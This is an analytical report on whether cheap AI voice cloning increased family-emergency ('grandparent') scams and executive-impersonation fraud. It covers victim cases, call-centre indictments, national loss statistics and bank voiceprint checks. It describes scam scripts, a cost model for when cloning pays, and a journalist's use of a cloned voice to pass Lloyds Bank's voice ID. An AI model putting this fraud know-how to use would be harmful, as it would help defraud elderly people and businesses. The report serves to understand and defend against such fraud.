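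### How little the voice had to do

Most of these scripts don't require a good imitation of the relative's voice. The supposed relative cries and says a few words, and then a stranger handles the questions and the money. Crying distorts the pitch and rhythm that make a voice recognisable, and listeners in experiments found short clips harder to judge than long ones.

The callers also give excuses for a voice that sounds wrong. In February 2020, Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer with more than 40 years' experience, took a call from his crying "son", who said he had been arrested after a crash and might have a broken nose. Schildhorn (2023), in *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, says the voice had his son's exact cadence and that AI was the only explanation he could think of. But when he offered to ring back, the caller replied that the police had taken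 his phone. In 2020, a human impostor could handle that sort of exchange much more easily than someone typing words into cloning software.

Schildhorn's caller claimed to have injured a pregnant woman, and someone posing as a public defender soon took over the call. Brightwell heard almost the same story five years later. The script evidently changed little after cheap voice cloning arrived, as one would expect if it already worked without a cloned voice.

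Some callers rely even less on the voice. *RNC Warns of Ongoing Grandparent Scam* (Royal Newfoundland Constabulary, 2025) describes an October 2025 call in which a supposed police officer did the talking while a woman heard what she believed was a family member pleading in the background. *Her grandson's voice said he was under arrest* describes an Ontario case in which a supposed police officer spoke first. By the time the grandson's voice came on and asked for help, his grandmother already believed he was in trouble.

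Del Mastro's call may have needed no clone either. The man opened with "Hello? Who is this?" and, before she heard the voice, asked whether her daughter had panic attacks. Someone who had cloned a particular woman's voice should have known whose mother he was calling, although he may have been checking that the right person had answered. If he was dialling at random, a recording of any young woman crying might have been enough. Del Mastro wrote on a fundraising page, *Support for Deborah and Paul After a Terrifying Scam*, that she had no idea how he had connected her to her daughter's voice.

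### The call centres

The best comparison is with large groups that did not visibly depend on cloning. In March 2025 US prosecutors in Vermont unsealed an indictment against 25 Canadians. Investigators from the IRS, the US tax agency, worked on the case. The agency's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025) says the group took more than $21 million from elderly people in over 40 states between the summer of 2021 and 4 June 2024. That is roughly $600,000 a month. The charges remain unproven.

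In the alleged scheme, one caller in a Montreal-area call centre posed as a grandchild who had crashed a car and needed bail. Another posed as the grandchild's lawyer, often citing a "gag order" that forbade the victim to tell anyone. A third person, posing as a bail bondsman, collected the cash from the victim's home, and the group moved it to Canada, sometimes through cryptocurrency. When Canadian police raided several call centres in June 2024, they found many of the defendants on the phone to people in Virginia.

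A later IRS announcement, *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment* (2026), reports that police found call lists on one defendant's desk with names, addresses, phone numbers, ages and annual incomes. He has pleaded not guilty. The callers worked from a script that the group had refined over time, and typically asked for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The case now has 41 defendants, including the seven in the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”* (2026) and nine whom prosecutors had charged earlier.

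None of the three announcements mentions a cloned voice, though that doesn't prove the callers never used one. The group was operating before cheap cloning was available and continued for about 17 months after ElevenLabs opened to the public. It could easily afford a $5 subscription. If cloned voices had greatly increased its takings, investigators who raided working call centres would probably have noticed, and prosecutors would have had good reason to say so.

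CBC News' *Grandparent scams steal millions from seniors* found that a strikingly similar Montreal network had allegedly operated earlier, from 2019 until arrests in March 2021, with the same kind of call-centre "cells", daily victim lists and American collectors. The next group started within months. Another ring took over $3 million from hundreds of Americans between August 2020 and May 2021, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2025). Difficulty impersonating grandchildren convincingly does not seem to have held any of these groups back much.

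Other gangs did not pose as the grandchild. In Ontario, police arrested 14 people in *Project Sharp*, a Hamilton Police Service investigation. The callers posed as police officers or lawyers with a relative in custody, CHCH reported, so they had no familiar voice to imitate. Over four months in 2024, at least 126 victims lost about C$739,000, or nearly C$5,900 each. German police have long dealt with a similar fraud they call the *Schockanruf*, or shock call. The caller says a relative has caused a fatal accident, sometimes with sobbing on the line. A supposed officer or prosecutor demands bail in cash or valuables, which a courier collects.

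The fraud can also be carried out by text message, without any voice. In Britain and Australia, people call this the "Hi Mum" scam, after its usual opening. The sender claims to be a son or daughter with a new or broken phone, which explains both the strange number and the refusal to talk, and soon asks for help with a bill. CHCH mentions the same "broken phone" story in Canada, and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (2024) was tracking emergency scams by text message and social media.

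These messages are a problem for the last-bottleneck claim. Criminals who couldn't imitate a child's voice gave parents a plausible reason for texting instead, and could then approach many parents at once without paying anyone to speak to them. A text causes less of the fear that makes a sobbing call so effective, and a careful parent may insist on hearing a voice. A cloned voice could help convince that parent, but it would be improving a fraud that criminals could already commit without one.

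### What a clone costs someone who dials strangers

Using the software is the easiest part of a cloned call. The fraudster first has to find out who the victim's relatives are, choose one the victim would rush to help, and get a usable recording of that person. The fraudster has to repeat this work for each new family.

| | Call centre without clones | Call with a clone of one relative |
|---|---|---|
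| Cost per attempt | Minutes of labour and a share of a call list | The same, plus research and cheap software |
| Audio research | None | A recording linked to the right family |
| Caller labour | A "grandchild" and a "lawyer" | A clip can replace the "grandchild"; someone still plays the other roles |
| Collection | Couriers, then cash or cryptocurrency | Couriers, bitcoin terminals or money transfers |
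| Loss per victim | About C$5,900 in Ontario; more than $21,000 in the Vermont case if it had under 1,000 victims | $5,400 to about $15,450 in the three suspected cases with a known payment |

The last row is weak evidence. Officials describe the Vermont victims only as "hundreds", and some may have paid more than once. The suspected clone cases became public because families talked to reporters or senators. Still, the sums overlap, and nothing in them suggests that a familiar voice extracts far more money from a household. A household's savings limit the loss however good the voice is. The Del Mastros' caller lowered his last demand from $2,000 to the $1,200 they had left.

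If callers' time is the main cost and the typical payment stays the same, a clone is worth preparing only when:

success rate with a clone ÷ success rate without one > 1 + (research time ÷ time per ordinary attempt)

Suppose an ordinary attempt takes four minutes on average, counting unanswered calls, and the research takes 20. The clone would have to make each attempt six times as likely to succeed just to match the number of successes per hour from ordinary calls. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the cloned sister persuaded only about 1.5 times as large a share of participants as the human-voiced grandparent scam. Even if the clone caused that whole gap and the different script caused none of it, the fraudster could spend only two minutes on research per attempt before falling behind ordinary calls.

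A fraudster might save time by calling first and cloning a voice only for people who seemed receptive, but the delay would give the victim a chance to speak to the real relative, which the caller's urgency is meant to prevent. Researching a family makes more sense if it is wealthy, since a large enough payment would justify hours of work, but the families in the known cases don't look like such targets.

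Automatically matching voices to relatives would change this calculation. The Vermont lists reportedly held addresses and incomes, and a system that added a grandchild's name and a usable recording to each entry would nearly eliminate the research time. Any improvement in the success rate would then justify the effort. Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association warns in *Testimony of Paul Benda* (2026) that criminals can already use AI to combine details from social media, obituaries, data brokers and stolen records, making a generic scam look like a personal emergency. He says AI is "industrializing" traditional scams, not replacing them.

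Even then, somebody would have to collect the money. A courier can visit only so many homes in a day, and each visit means meeting a victim who may have called the police. Police made the Gander arrest on a doorstep, and the Royal Newfoundland Constabulary's *RNC Make an Arrest Following Fraud Operation in St. John’s* (2023) records that officers caught Gillen at the St. John's airport. Automatic cloning would therefore push gangs to choose richer victims or use payments that need no courier.

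The arrival of voice cloning should be visible in police reports as clusters of families in one area who all heard a caller use a relative's name and voice. A wave of calls in Nanaimo, British Columbia, in March 2024 did not fit this pattern. The Nanaimo RCMP (2024) received about twenty reports within hours, mostly about a grandson supposedly in jail after a crash with a pregnant woman, and linked one of the calls to AI. Some people lost between $3,000 and $8,000.

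### Does a clone catch careful people?

The case for taking cloning more seriously is that it may deceive people who would have seen through the old method. Benda argues that it can remove one of the most important reasons to question the call. The Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) goes further, calling AI-generated scams "far more convincing and effective" than traditional ones. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voices and persuasion, told Arshad that people tend to become less wary when a voice has a timbre like that of someone they know.

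Several victims' accounts fit this view. Perkin's parents had doubts, but the voice convinced them. DeStefano was correctly warned about AI during the call but rejected the warning because she trusted what she heard. In two Montreal-area calls, described in CTV News' *The voice was almost identical*, the supposed grandson switched between English and Italian as the real one would, and in at least one he used family nicknames. An ordinary call-centre actor could hardly have done that for a stranger's family, so someone had researched the family or knew it. A clone seems more plausible in these calls than in most of the other cases.

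But careful people believed callers before voice cloning was cheap. Schildhorn, an experienced lawyer who had worked on securities fraud cases, had "no doubt" in February 2020 that he was hearing his son. His caller was probably human, which would mean that a person could already fool him without a cloned voice. After he went public, dozens of people who had lost money contacted him. Card said that what her own caller told her "wasn't a very convincing story" and "didn't have to be any better than what it was".

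Schildhorn also recognised the voice but didn't pay. The calls stopped while he was driving to the bank, giving him time to think and ring his daughter-in-law and a lawyer friend. His son was soon on a video call, unharmed. One of the Montreal callers failed because he asked a grandmother with limited mobility to go to the bank, which her real grandson would have known she couldn't do. In both cases the family accepted the voice, or nearly did, and something else revealed the fraud.

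Cloning probably adds some victims, mainly people who would have noticed a wrong voice and hung up. They are hard to identify in the record because everyone who pays describes being convinced, whether by software, an actor or their own fear. A good test would compare people who received the same script with and without a clone of their own relative, and count how many tried to check the story before agreeing to pay. The published cases suggest the effect is real but much smaller than the committee claimed, since the older method was already convincing enough to support large organisations for years.

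### Safe words and calling back

Nearly everyone who comments on these frauds recommends a family safe word, agreed in advance, that a real relative could give on request. Hyun, Brightwell's family and Erin West of the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock all recommend one. None of the victims in these cases is reported to have had one before the call. DeStefano asked senators how often they had made their own child prove who was calling, and said the answer was almost certainly never.

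Unlike a call-back check, a safe word lets the listener test the caller without hanging up. Del Mastro was afraid to end the call because the man had told her she would never see her daughter again if they lost contact. But the word only tests the supposed relative, and the "lawyer" or kidnapper may have taken the phone by then. He can also say the relative is too upset to remember it. A refusal should count as a failed test, though a parent would need courage to treat it as one.

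Families without a safe word can ask a personal question. The FTC suggests asking what kind of dog the person has or where they spent last Thanksgiving. Both answers may be on social media, where a fraudster looking for a recording of the person's voice could have seen them. A question about something trivial and private would be safer, like the one about a book recommendation that exposed the caller in the Ferrari case.

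There is better evidence that people check by contacting someone else. During the Nanaimo wave, many residents rang the police to ask whether a relative was in jail, and most of the reports involved no loss. Schildhorn, DeStefano and the woman in the October 2025 Newfoundland case learned the truth from their families before sending any money. Brightwell and Del Mastro learned it the same way, but only after paying. The check exposed the fraud every time someone made it, but the callers are good at delaying it. They say that the police have taken the relative's phone, invent a gag order, or keep the victim talking for hours.

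A second person with another phone can get around most of this. Other parents near DeStefano rang 911 and found her husband while she dealt with the caller. Del Mastro left home alone after mouthing to her husband that their daughter had been kidnapped, and by the time he joined her, the caller was listening to them both. Her family now share their locations through their phones, so any of them can check where a supposedly kidnapped relative is without speaking.

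## What the loss figures show from 2019 to 2026

National loss figures can show a surge even if nobody realises a voice was cloned. A company that has wired money to a fake chief executive may never learn how the caller did it, but its loss enters the totals if it reports the fraud. If cloning was the last missing capability, losses to executive impersonation and family-emergency fraud should have grown faster than losses to other frauds after 2023, when convincing clones became cheap.

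Investment fraud is the main comparison here because it doesn't require the voice of anyone the victim knows. But investment fraudsters do use AI to produce thousands of different conversations and to fake celebrity endorsements, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The comparison is therefore informative about the cloning of familiar voices, but not about AI in general.

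### Business email compromise in the United States

BEC losses grew much faster before cheap voice cloning than after it. They rose from $1.3 billion in 2018 to $2.95 billion in 2023, an average of about 18% a year, and then by less than 2% a year to 2025. Some of the earlier growth may have happened in 2023, but it would be hard to attribute a surge to cloning if it stopped just as clones were improving.

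| Fraud reported to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 | Share of 2025 losses involving cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEC | $2.95bn | $2.77bn | $3.05bn | +3% | 3% |
| Investment | $4.57bn | $6.57bn | $8.65bn | +89% | 84% |
| Tech and customer support | $0.92bn | $1.46bn | $2.13bn | +131% | 57% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39bn | $0.41bn | $0.80bn | +102% | 35% |
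| Romance and confidence, including grandparent scams | $0.65bn | $0.67bn | $0.93bn | +42% | 42% |
| All complaints | $12.5bn | $16.6bn | $20.9bn | +67% | 54% |

Losses barely grew in the category where imitating a particular person's voice should help most. Losses to callers posing as technicians or government officials more than doubled in two years, but these callers are strangers to the victim and can use any voice.

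Cryptocurrency may be another reason for the difference. As the last column shows, it figured in most investment and tech-support losses but in only a small share of BEC losses, where victims mostly pay by bank transfer. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the difficulty of moving money limits these crimes. The fit is loose, since tech-support fraud grew faster than investment fraud despite a smaller cryptocurrency share, and the FBI applies the cryptocurrency label to any complaint that mentions virtual currency.

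The BEC total combines losses from executive impersonation and redirected invoices. British banks count the two separately, and in 2023 chief-executive fraud made up about 19% of their combined losses. If the American split was similar, executive impersonation cost about $550 million that year. Those losses could have doubled by 2025 without showing in the BEC total if the rest of BEC had fallen by about a fifth, which is close to the 18% fall in British invoice fraud over the same period. A fivefold rise could not have been offset this way, because it would have left almost nothing in the total for other kinds of BEC.

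In 2025, BEC losses rose 10% and complaints rose 16%. This could be the beginning of a surge delayed by slow adoption. But total losses reported to the FBI rose 26% that year, so BEC's share of them fell.

It seems unlikely that a drop in reporting hid a real surge. If victims report a constant share of their losses, however small, recorded losses grow at the same rate as true losses. Recorded BEC losses rose 3% between 2023 and 2025. For true losses to have doubled over that period, the share reported would have had to fall by almost half, even though complaints of most kinds were increasing.

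### Chief-executive fraud in Britain

Britain has the cleanest series on executive impersonation, although comparable figures start only in 2020. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, counts cases in which someone posed as an organisation's head or another senior figure to obtain an urgent payment. The averages below are its reported losses divided by its number of cases.

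| Year | Chief-executive fraud | Cases | Average loss per case | Investment scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £4.8m | 357 | £13,400 | £109.4m |
| 2021 | £12.7m | 461 | £27,500 | £171.7m |
| 2022 | £13.4m | 432 | £31,000 | £114.1m |
| 2023 | £11.6m | 411 | £28,200 | £107.8m |
| 2024 | £11.9m | 277 | £43,000 | £158.1m |
| 2025 | £5.6m | 197 | £28,400 | £221.5m |

Losses to chief-executive fraud fell by 58% between 2022 and 2025, while losses to investment scams nearly doubled. The big rise in chief-executive fraud came in 2021, two years before cheap voice cloning. In 2024, fewer victims lost more on average, which looks a little like what Murray and colleagues call target uplift, but the average loss fell back in 2025. There were so few cases that one or two large losses could have caused the 2024 rise.

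UK Finance's figures may omit one large loss. The American indictment over the alleged $129 million fraud lists a British financial technology company that lost $11.6 million, or roughly £9 million, at some point between July 2024 and February 2026. That is more than UK Finance recorded for all chief-executive fraud in 2025. The company may have paid in 2024 or 2026, or from an account those figures don't cover. Totals this small can leave out much of the problem if a few multinationals pay from abroad or report a loss under another heading.

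The fall is more convincing because it extends to other impersonation frauds. Losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, and cases fell by about four-fifths. Frauds that began by phone or text accounted for 45% of the money lost in 2022 and 28% in 2025. The 2025 share is less certain because banks could not establish the origin of frauds making up 24% of losses that year, up from 4% in 2022. With those frauds excluded from both years, the phone and text share still fell from 47% to 37%.

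UK Finance attributes the fall in these frauds to banks' investment in prevention and their education of customers. It has an interest in saying so, but the frauds fell whether or not they required a familiar voice, which suggests a common cause. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that helped produce the report, recorded a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025 across nine British financial institutions. Lower losses despite more attempts would be consistent with successful defences, but the 62% covers every kind of scam, including the purchase and investment scams whose losses rose. UK Finance's figures leave out attempts in which nobody lost money, so neither source gives a success rate for chief-executive impersonation.

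Losses to telephone-banking fraud in Britain also provide a rough test of Sam Altman's warning about voiceprints, since they should have risen if clones were defeating voiceprint checks in large numbers. They were between £14.7 million and £17.6 million a year from 2020 to 2024, then fell to £7.9 million in 2025. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to voice-recognition software and partly to customers giving up telephone banking. The figures show no sign of the crisis Altman expected, though they don't prove that voiceprints were secure.

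### Emergency scams in Canada

Canadian losses to family-emergency fraud surged, but mostly before ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning tools to the public in January 2023. The RCMP (2023) reported that losses rose from C$2.4 million in 2021 to more than C$9.2 million in 2022. The increase was already visible during 2022, when a spokesman for the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, which collects the reports, called its cause "difficult to say" (CTV News, *Seniors lost $4.2M to grandparent scams this year*, 2022).

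Losses rose from 2021 to 2022 mostly because callers reached or persuaded more people. CTV News' *'Grandparent scams' increasing in Quebec and across the country* (2023) gives 323 victims for 2021, and the number for 2022 appears to be about 1,100. The average loss per victim rose much less, from about C$7,400 to C$8,400.

Losses then climbed again in early 2023. CTV News' *Emergency Grandparent scam on the rise* (2023) reported C$9.2 million for the first six months. CP24 later reported C$11.3 million for the whole year, which suggests losses of about C$2.1 million in the second half. It also reported more than C$491,000 for the period from 1 January to 16 February 2024.

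| Period | Reported losses | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | C$2.4m | C$6,600 |
| 2022 | C$9.2m | C$25,200 |
| January to June 2023 | C$9.2m | C$50,800 |
| July to December 2023 | C$2.1m | C$11,400 |
| 1 January to 16 February 2024 | C$0.49m | C$10,400 |

The best evidence for a cloning surge in any of these series is from the first half of 2023, when the daily rate doubled just as cheap cloning reached the public. But the rate then fell by more than three-quarters, even though the tools got better and stayed cheap. If the lack of cheap cloning had been the last bottleneck, the rate shouldn't have fallen six months later.

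A few organised groups could account for the rise and fall. Canadian losses in the first half of 2023 averaged about C$1.5 million a month, or just over US$1.1 million. The call-centre group charged in Vermont allegedly took about US$600,000 a month from Americans, so two groups of that size targeting Canadians would have been enough to produce that total. A national total this small can fall sharply when one such group switches to another country or loses its couriers.

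By 2025, emergency scams were no longer among the ten frauds that Canadians reported most often. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Top 10 frauds in 2025* (2026) lists relationship fraud tenth, with 1,093 reports, so emergency scams had at most that many, which is about the number of victims they had in 2022. Investment fraud losses rose from C$308.6 million in 2022, according to FCNB, New Brunswick's financial regulator, to C$351 million in 2025, much slower growth than in the United States or Britain.

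The later Canadian figures are seriously incomplete. According to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *2024 Annual Statistical Report*, staff had processed only 47% of that year's reports when they compiled the statistics, and they gave priority to high-value frauds. A C$6,000 bail scam is more likely to be left in the backlog than a C$300,000 investment fraud, so unprocessed reports could account for some of the apparent decline in emergency scams. The backlog doesn't explain the 2022 rise well, though, and that rise matters more for dating the surge.

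Canadians reported losing about C$351 million to all types of fraud in the first half of 2026, according to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Trends* (2026). At that pace, losses for the year would be about C$700 million, almost exactly the same as in 2025. The centre's list of fraud types with notable activity includes spear phishing, its category for targeted frauds against businesses, but not emergency scams.

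### The FBI's first count of AI-linked complaints

For 2025, the FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI for the first time. It found 22,364, with losses of about $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total reported losses. With no earlier count for comparison, these figures cannot show growth, but they do show where people mention AI.

| Type of fraud | AI-linked complaints | AI-linked losses | Share of that type's losses |
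|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| BEC | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | 0.9% |

Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI-linked losses. Business email compromise (BEC) had about the same AI-linked share as tech-support fraud, in which the caller has no familiar voice to copy. The BEC figure includes AI-written emails as well as cloned voices, so the share involving cloned voices must be smaller, at least among the cases that victims recognised.

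The breakdown by crime type is incomplete. The FBI says every complaint has exactly one type, but the AI-linked complaints across all the listed types add up to only 13,496, with losses of $799 million. That leaves about $95 million in losses unaccounted for. Even if all of it belonged to BEC, AI-linked complaints would account for only 4% of BEC losses.

Some news coverage made the figures sound more certain than they are. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI's phrase is "a reported AI-nexus". That label requires only a reference to AI, so a loss to a fake AI trading program could count even if the fraudsters used no AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, more accurately described the schemes as "referencing" AI.

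It is unclear whether the FBI's figure for distress scams covers only AI-linked cases. The FBI's report says that victims "claimed losses over $5 million in 2025 to distress scams". This sentence appears in the section on AI, directly after a description of cloned voices, which suggests that the figure is limited to AI-linked cases. But the section explicitly ties its totals for BEC, romance, employment and investment fraud to AI, and does not do so for distress scams. AARP, the American organisation for older people, mentions family-in-distress calls as part of the $893 million.

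The $5 million figure more likely covers only distress scams involving AI than all distress scams. If it covered them all, Americans would have reported losing less in a year than one group allegedly took from them at a rate of $600,000 a month, and less than Canada's much smaller population reported losing in 2023. But it could still cover them all, because grandparents who hand cash to a courier may call the local police and never file an internet-crime complaint. In either case, victims reported losing at most about $5 million to distress scams that they told the FBI involved AI, or 0.02% of all reported losses.

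### How wrong could the count be?

A complaint mentions AI if the fraudster used it and the victim noticed, or if the fraudster didn't use it and the victim wrongly suspected it. As a formula:

share mentioning AI = *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Here *s* is the true share of frauds that used AI, *d* is the chance that a victim mentions AI when the fraudster used it, and *f* is the chance that a victim mentions it when the fraudster did not. Of the 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, 0.55% mentioned AI. If one in ten victims of AI fraud mentions AI and no other victim does, the estimated true share is 5.5%. If one in 200 of the other victims also mentions AI, the estimate falls about tenfold, to 0.5%.

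SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", which assumes that false alarms are rare. Listening experiments do show that clones often pass unnoticed, and a well-written email gives no sign of whether AI wrote it. But families have blamed AI for calls in 2020 and 2022 that a human actor probably made. Years of news stories about cloned voices must have made that suspicion more common, and may also have made people more willing to report a scam.

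The alleged $129 million fraud provides an outside check on the FBI's figure for all AI-linked BEC in 2025. The group allegedly took an average of about $77 million a year, two and a half times that figure. Many victims were foreign, though foreign companies can also complain to the FBI. American companies account for 64% of the six itemised losses. If that share applied to all the takings, Americans would have lost about $49 million in 2025, but American prosecutors may have chosen mostly American examples. If Americans accounted for more than 39% of the takings, their losses to this one group would exceed the FBI's figure.

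The size of individual losses supports the same conclusion. The average AI-linked BEC complaint involved about $224,000, while the six companies on the prosecutors' list lost an average of $5.3 million. Six losses of that size would exceed the FBI's total for all AI-linked BEC complaints. Most of the group's victims in 2025 therefore either did not complain to the FBI or did not mention AI when they did.

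So the FBI probably undercounts AI-linked BEC, perhaps severely, but this does little to support the last-bottleneck claim. If the group's victims reported the fraud as ordinary BEC, their losses are already included in the $3.05 billion. If the FBI missed the group completely, adding its $77 million would raise the AI-linked share of BEC to only about 3.5%. Cloning would be a major part of BEC only if many more such groups had gone undetected.

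Changes in how agencies sort complaints can also create false trends. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 to 48,064, while phishing complaints from all ages fell by a third. Older people are unlikely to have become 17 times as likely to receive phishing messages in two years, so a change in recording is a more likely cause. Grandparent scams are especially hard to track because the FBI puts them in the same category as romance fraud. If losses from grandparent scams doubled from a few million dollars, the increase would be hard to notice in the category's $929 million.

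### Surveys, vendors and police

Surveys include people who never report scams. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults for *United States of Scams* (2026), and 10% said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. Of the scams they described, 12% included "AI or a deepfake", far more than the 2.2% of FBI complaints that mention AI.

The two figures measure different things. Gallup asked every victim directly about AI, which prompts people to consider it, and counted only scams in which someone lost money. Its question also covered fake pictures, videos and text. Only 15% of the scams began with a phone call, so most of the 12% may not have involved a voice. The percentage is based on roughly 60 accounts from people who, as Gallup acknowledges, may have found AI hard to detect. If half the victims of AI scams noticed the AI, and 10% of other victims wrongly thought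 AI was used, a true share of 5% would produce Gallup's 12%.

Gallup estimates that scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025, while losses reported to the FTC came to $16 billion. Only 13% of victims had told the FTC or federal law enforcement. Victims reported 20% of scams costing $2,000 or more but 3% of those under $125. Official figures therefore capture large losses better than small ones, which should make executive fraud more visible than family-emergency fraud. Survey estimates of how many adults have ever been scammed also vary a good deal. Gallup found that 24% had been scammed at some time, while AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that 17% had been scammed into giving away money.

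Some larger estimates add no new evidence about AI. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The federation started from the FBI's data, and its total losses and its AI figure are both about seven times the FBI's. The AI figure therefore appears to be the FBI's $893 million scaled up to allow for unreported crime, so it would repeat any errors victims made about whether AI was involved.

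Figures from security vendors are weaker still. The claim that one in four adults has experienced an AI voice scam comes from a 2023 survey by McAfee, which sells security software. That quarter includes people who only knew someone who reported one. The survey also appeared months after cheap voice cloning reached the public, so it is hard to believe that so many people had already encountered a cloned voice. By comparison, Gallup's figures imply that under 1% of adults lost money in 2025 to a scam they thought involved AI.

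Another vendor reported that AI fraud grew by 1,210%. That is a thirteenfold rise, which could be from 10 suspicious calls to 131 or from 10,000 to 131,000. A company that detects fake voices will also find more of them when it gains customers or improves its software, even if criminals change nothing. Neither vendor's figure measures the money lost, which would have to rise if successful fraud had surged.

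Police counts depend just as much on how the fraud is defined. Hong Kong police recorded only three deepfake cases in the first eleven months of 2024. Toronto police said that about one in six of some 17,000 fraud reports in 2026, or about 2,800, were AI-aided impersonation scams (Blake, 2026, *Toronto Police Warn AI Scams Now Impersonate Banks and Telcos*).

Toronto's criminals are unlikely to be much more advanced than those who robbed Arup in Hong Kong, so the difference between the two cities' figures probably comes from how cases are counted. Police are unlikely to have recordings or seized computers for 2,800 reports, so Toronto's figure probably includes many scams that only looked or sounded like AI. Hong Kong's figure may leave out almost all cloning that nobody proved. The true share could lie anywhere in the wide gap between the two figures.

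### Which explanations fit

For executive impersonation, the British figures support the view that defenders adapted. Losses stalled, then fell alongside those from other impersonation frauds that faced the same banks. Australia provides some loose support, since the National Anti-Scam Centre reported that losses to all scams there fell by almost 26% in 2024 and credited coordinated action. In the American figures, by contrast, BEC losses levelled off without falling, while fraud moved into categories where victims could pay in cryptocurrency. That fits the view that another step still limits the crime, probably getting large payments past companies and banks to where they can't be recovered.

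Substitutes matter too, though the totals can't separate their effect from these other causes. If cloned voices replaced human impersonators and fake emails, BEC losses would have looked much as they did. Executive impersonation in the United States could still have doubled, but the totals rule out a surge large enough to dominate BEC.

The record for family-emergency fraud best fits the explanation that callers already had a substitute for voice cloning. Canadian losses nearly quadrupled in 2022, when callers had to rely almost entirely on actors, and fell later as clones improved. The supply of organised callers and couriers probably limited how much of this fraud took place. This conclusion is less secure than the one for executive fraud because it rests mainly on incomplete records from one country, and the FBI does not publish separate figures for these scams.

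The last-bottleneck claim could still be right if criminals have been slow to adopt voice cloning. The 2025 rise in American BEC and the spear-phishing activity that Canada noted in 2026 could be early signs of a delayed surge. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so its next report should cover 2026, the first full year after Altman's warning. If that report shows BEC growing faster than fraud as a whole, for the first time since cloning became cheap, the case for a delayed surge will be much stronger.

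## How banks changed the way they verify customers and payments

A cloned voice can fool a bank's software and let a criminal into a customer's account, or it can fool the customer into sending the money. Dropping voice checks ends the first problem, but it would not have helped Arup or the Del Mastros, because the people who made those payments were who they claimed to be and would have passed any identity check.

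The losses also tend to fall on different people. In Britain and the United States, a bank generally has to refund a customer if a criminal breaks into their account. Customers who make a payment because a caller deceived them have had much weaker rights to a refund. Banks have therefore had more reason to prevent break-ins than to prevent payments made through deception.

### How a voiceprint check works

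AIB's *What is Voice ID?*, a customer page from the Irish bank, describes a typical system. The customer calls, passes the usual security checks and says "My Voice is my Password" so that software can make a voiceprint from more than 100 features, such as pitch, cadence and the length of the vocal tract. On later calls the customer repeats the phrase, and the software scores how closely the voice matches the voiceprint. HSBC's *Voice ID* uses the same phrase, which new users say up to five times.

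Some banks verify a customer's voice without a set phrase. According to Chase's *Security as unique as your voice*, the American bank builds the voiceprint while the customer talks to a representative, and can then recognise the customer on the next call. This should be harder to defeat with a clone, because the clone would have to answer the representative's questions. A prepared clip, which became cheap to make in 2023, is enough when every customer says the same phrase.

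The bank also has to choose the lowest score it will accept. AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*, a technical page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, shows that companies using its voice service could set this threshold anywhere from 0 to 100. Raising the threshold lets in fewer strangers (false matches) but turns away more genuine customers (false non-matches), perhaps because they have a cold or a bad line. The invented numbers below show this trade-off.

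| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Customers rejected | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 60% |
| 80 | 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 40% |
| 90 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 15% |

Banks could easily miss how often their systems accept cloned voices. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US government's standards agency, require biometric systems to accept no more than one impostor in 10,000 and recommend that they reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. But the first test uses "zero-effort" impostors, who make no attempt to sound or look like the customer, so a system could pass it and still accept 40% of clones.

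The rate that matters to the bank depends on who is calling:

share of false callers accepted = (1 − *q*) × *m* + *q* × *c*

Here *q* is the share of false callers who use a clone, *m* is the false match rate for ordinary impostors, and *c* is the rate at which clones pass. If one false caller in 100 uses a clone, the system set to a threshold of 80 accepts about 0.41% of false callers. That is 41 times the rate in the test, even though the software is the same and the test result is still correct.

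Raising the threshold to 90 would keep out more clones but turn away one customer in five. Many systems therefore try to detect artificial speech separately. AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* describes a second score, also from 0 to 100, for how likely the voice is to be fake. The second score helps only if the detector keeps up with the cloning software, and it adds another threshold at which the bank can wrongly reject a customer.

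A clone's chance of passing also depends on how many tries the system allows. If a clone has a 10% chance of passing on each try and the tries are independent, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries. In practice, a clone that fails once will probably fail again unless the criminal improves it. NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system detects fakes well enough, before the user must wait at least 30 seconds between tries.

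### The Lloyds test and those that followed

In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank’s voice ID security* reports that he cloned his voice with ElevenLabs, using about five minutes of his speech, and played the clone on the bank's automated phone line. The system rejected it several times, but after a few adjustments it accepted a clip of the clone saying the passphrase. He otherwise needed only his date of birth.

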